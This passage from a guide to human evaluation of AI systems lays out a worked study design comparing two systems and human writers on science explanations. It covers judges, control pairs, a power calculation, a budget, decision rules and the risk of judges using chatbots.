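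A good report gives the wins, losses and ties as counts, the exact questions, the judges' background, pay and time, how many people were excluded and why, and the results on the control pairs. Publishing the individual votes, without names, lets other researchers apply a different tie rule or measure of agreement.

### A worked design

Suppose a team wants to know whether system A explains everyday science better than system B to adults who haven't studied it, and how both compare with human writers. The team writes this plan before collecting any votes.

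1. **Questions and answers.** The team draws 360 questions at random from those that people posted online in the past month. Both systems answer all of them in about 250 words. Writers with a degree in the subject answer a random 180 in the same length, with 30 minutes for each and no chatbot.
2. **Fact checks.** Subject experts who don't know where an answer came from spend five minutes on each one, looking for serious errors. A second expert repeats 180 of the 900 checks.
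3. **Judges.** Seventy-two adults without a science degree each see three worked examples and then judge 15 pairs, in two sessions three days apart. They have about three minutes for each pair.
4. **Questions to the judges.** Judges say which answer would be more useful to a curious person who has never studied the subject, with options for "no clear difference" and "both are poor". They then say which is easier to follow, whether the choice was difficult and, in a sentence, why they made it.
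5. **Exclusions.** The team replaces anyone who takes less than 20 minutes in total or prefers an answer to a different question. Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6% of their participants, so the team plans to recruit 90 people to keep 72.

Each judge's 15 pairs are made up as follows:

| Pairs per judge | What the judge compares | Total votes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | System A and system B | 360 |
| 5 | One of the systems and the human answer | 360 |
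| 2 | A and B, on pairs that another judge also sees | 144 |
| 1 | An A and B pair from the first session, in reverse order | 72 |
| 1 | An accurate answer and a copy with a planted error | 72 |
| 1 | A relevant answer and an answer to a different question | 72 |

The number of questions is based on the power calculation in the previous section, which requires 195 independent decisive votes to detect a 60% preference. If a quarter of the 360 votes comparing A and B are ties, 270 decisive votes remain, an average of 3.75 per judge. With a correlation of 0.1 between votes from the same judge, these are equivalent to about 212 independent votes. After the same adjustments, the 180 votes comparing each system with the human answers are equivalent to about 124, enough to detect a preference of about 63%.

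| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 90 people × 45 minutes, at $15 an hour | $1,013 |
| Human answers | 180 answers × 30 minutes, at $31 an hour | $2,790 |
| Fact checks | 1,080 checks × 5 minutes, at $31 an hour | $2,790 |
| Fees, tax and a pilot | Half of the above, close to the share in CrowdRAG-25 | $3,296 |
| Total | | $9,889 |

The readers' votes are the cheapest part of the test. Dropping the fact checks would save over $4,000, including fees, but a fluent system that makes factual errors could then win.

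The main result is A's win rate against B, excluding ties and counting only the first vote on each pair. The team will call A better only if the whole 95% interval for this win rate is above 50% and the fact checks rule out a serious-error rate for A that is five percentage points higher than B's. If A wins 162 votes, loses 108 and ties 90, its win rate is 60%, with an interval of 53% to 67% after allowing for repeated votes by the same judges. The team will also report the win rate with each tie counted as half a win (57.5% in this example) and the win rate for pairs in which the two answers' lengths are within 10% of each other.

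Fifteen votes are too few to identify individual judges who use a chatbot, so the team estimates how much such judges could skew the result. It has a chatbot judge the same pairs. If the chatbot prefers A on 80% of them and a fifth of the votes came from chatbots, a 60% win rate for A would mean that genuine judges preferred A 55% of the time, so A's true lead would be half as large as it appeared.

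Nobody looks at who is winning until all 72 judges have finished. Checking the result at five evenly spaced points and stopping as soon as it looks significant would raise the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 14%. One person may count the ties before then, because their number doesn't show which system is ahead. If there are fewer than 270 decisive votes on A and B, the team adds as many as 90 new questions and 18 new judges, for about $1,000, then stops regardless of the result.
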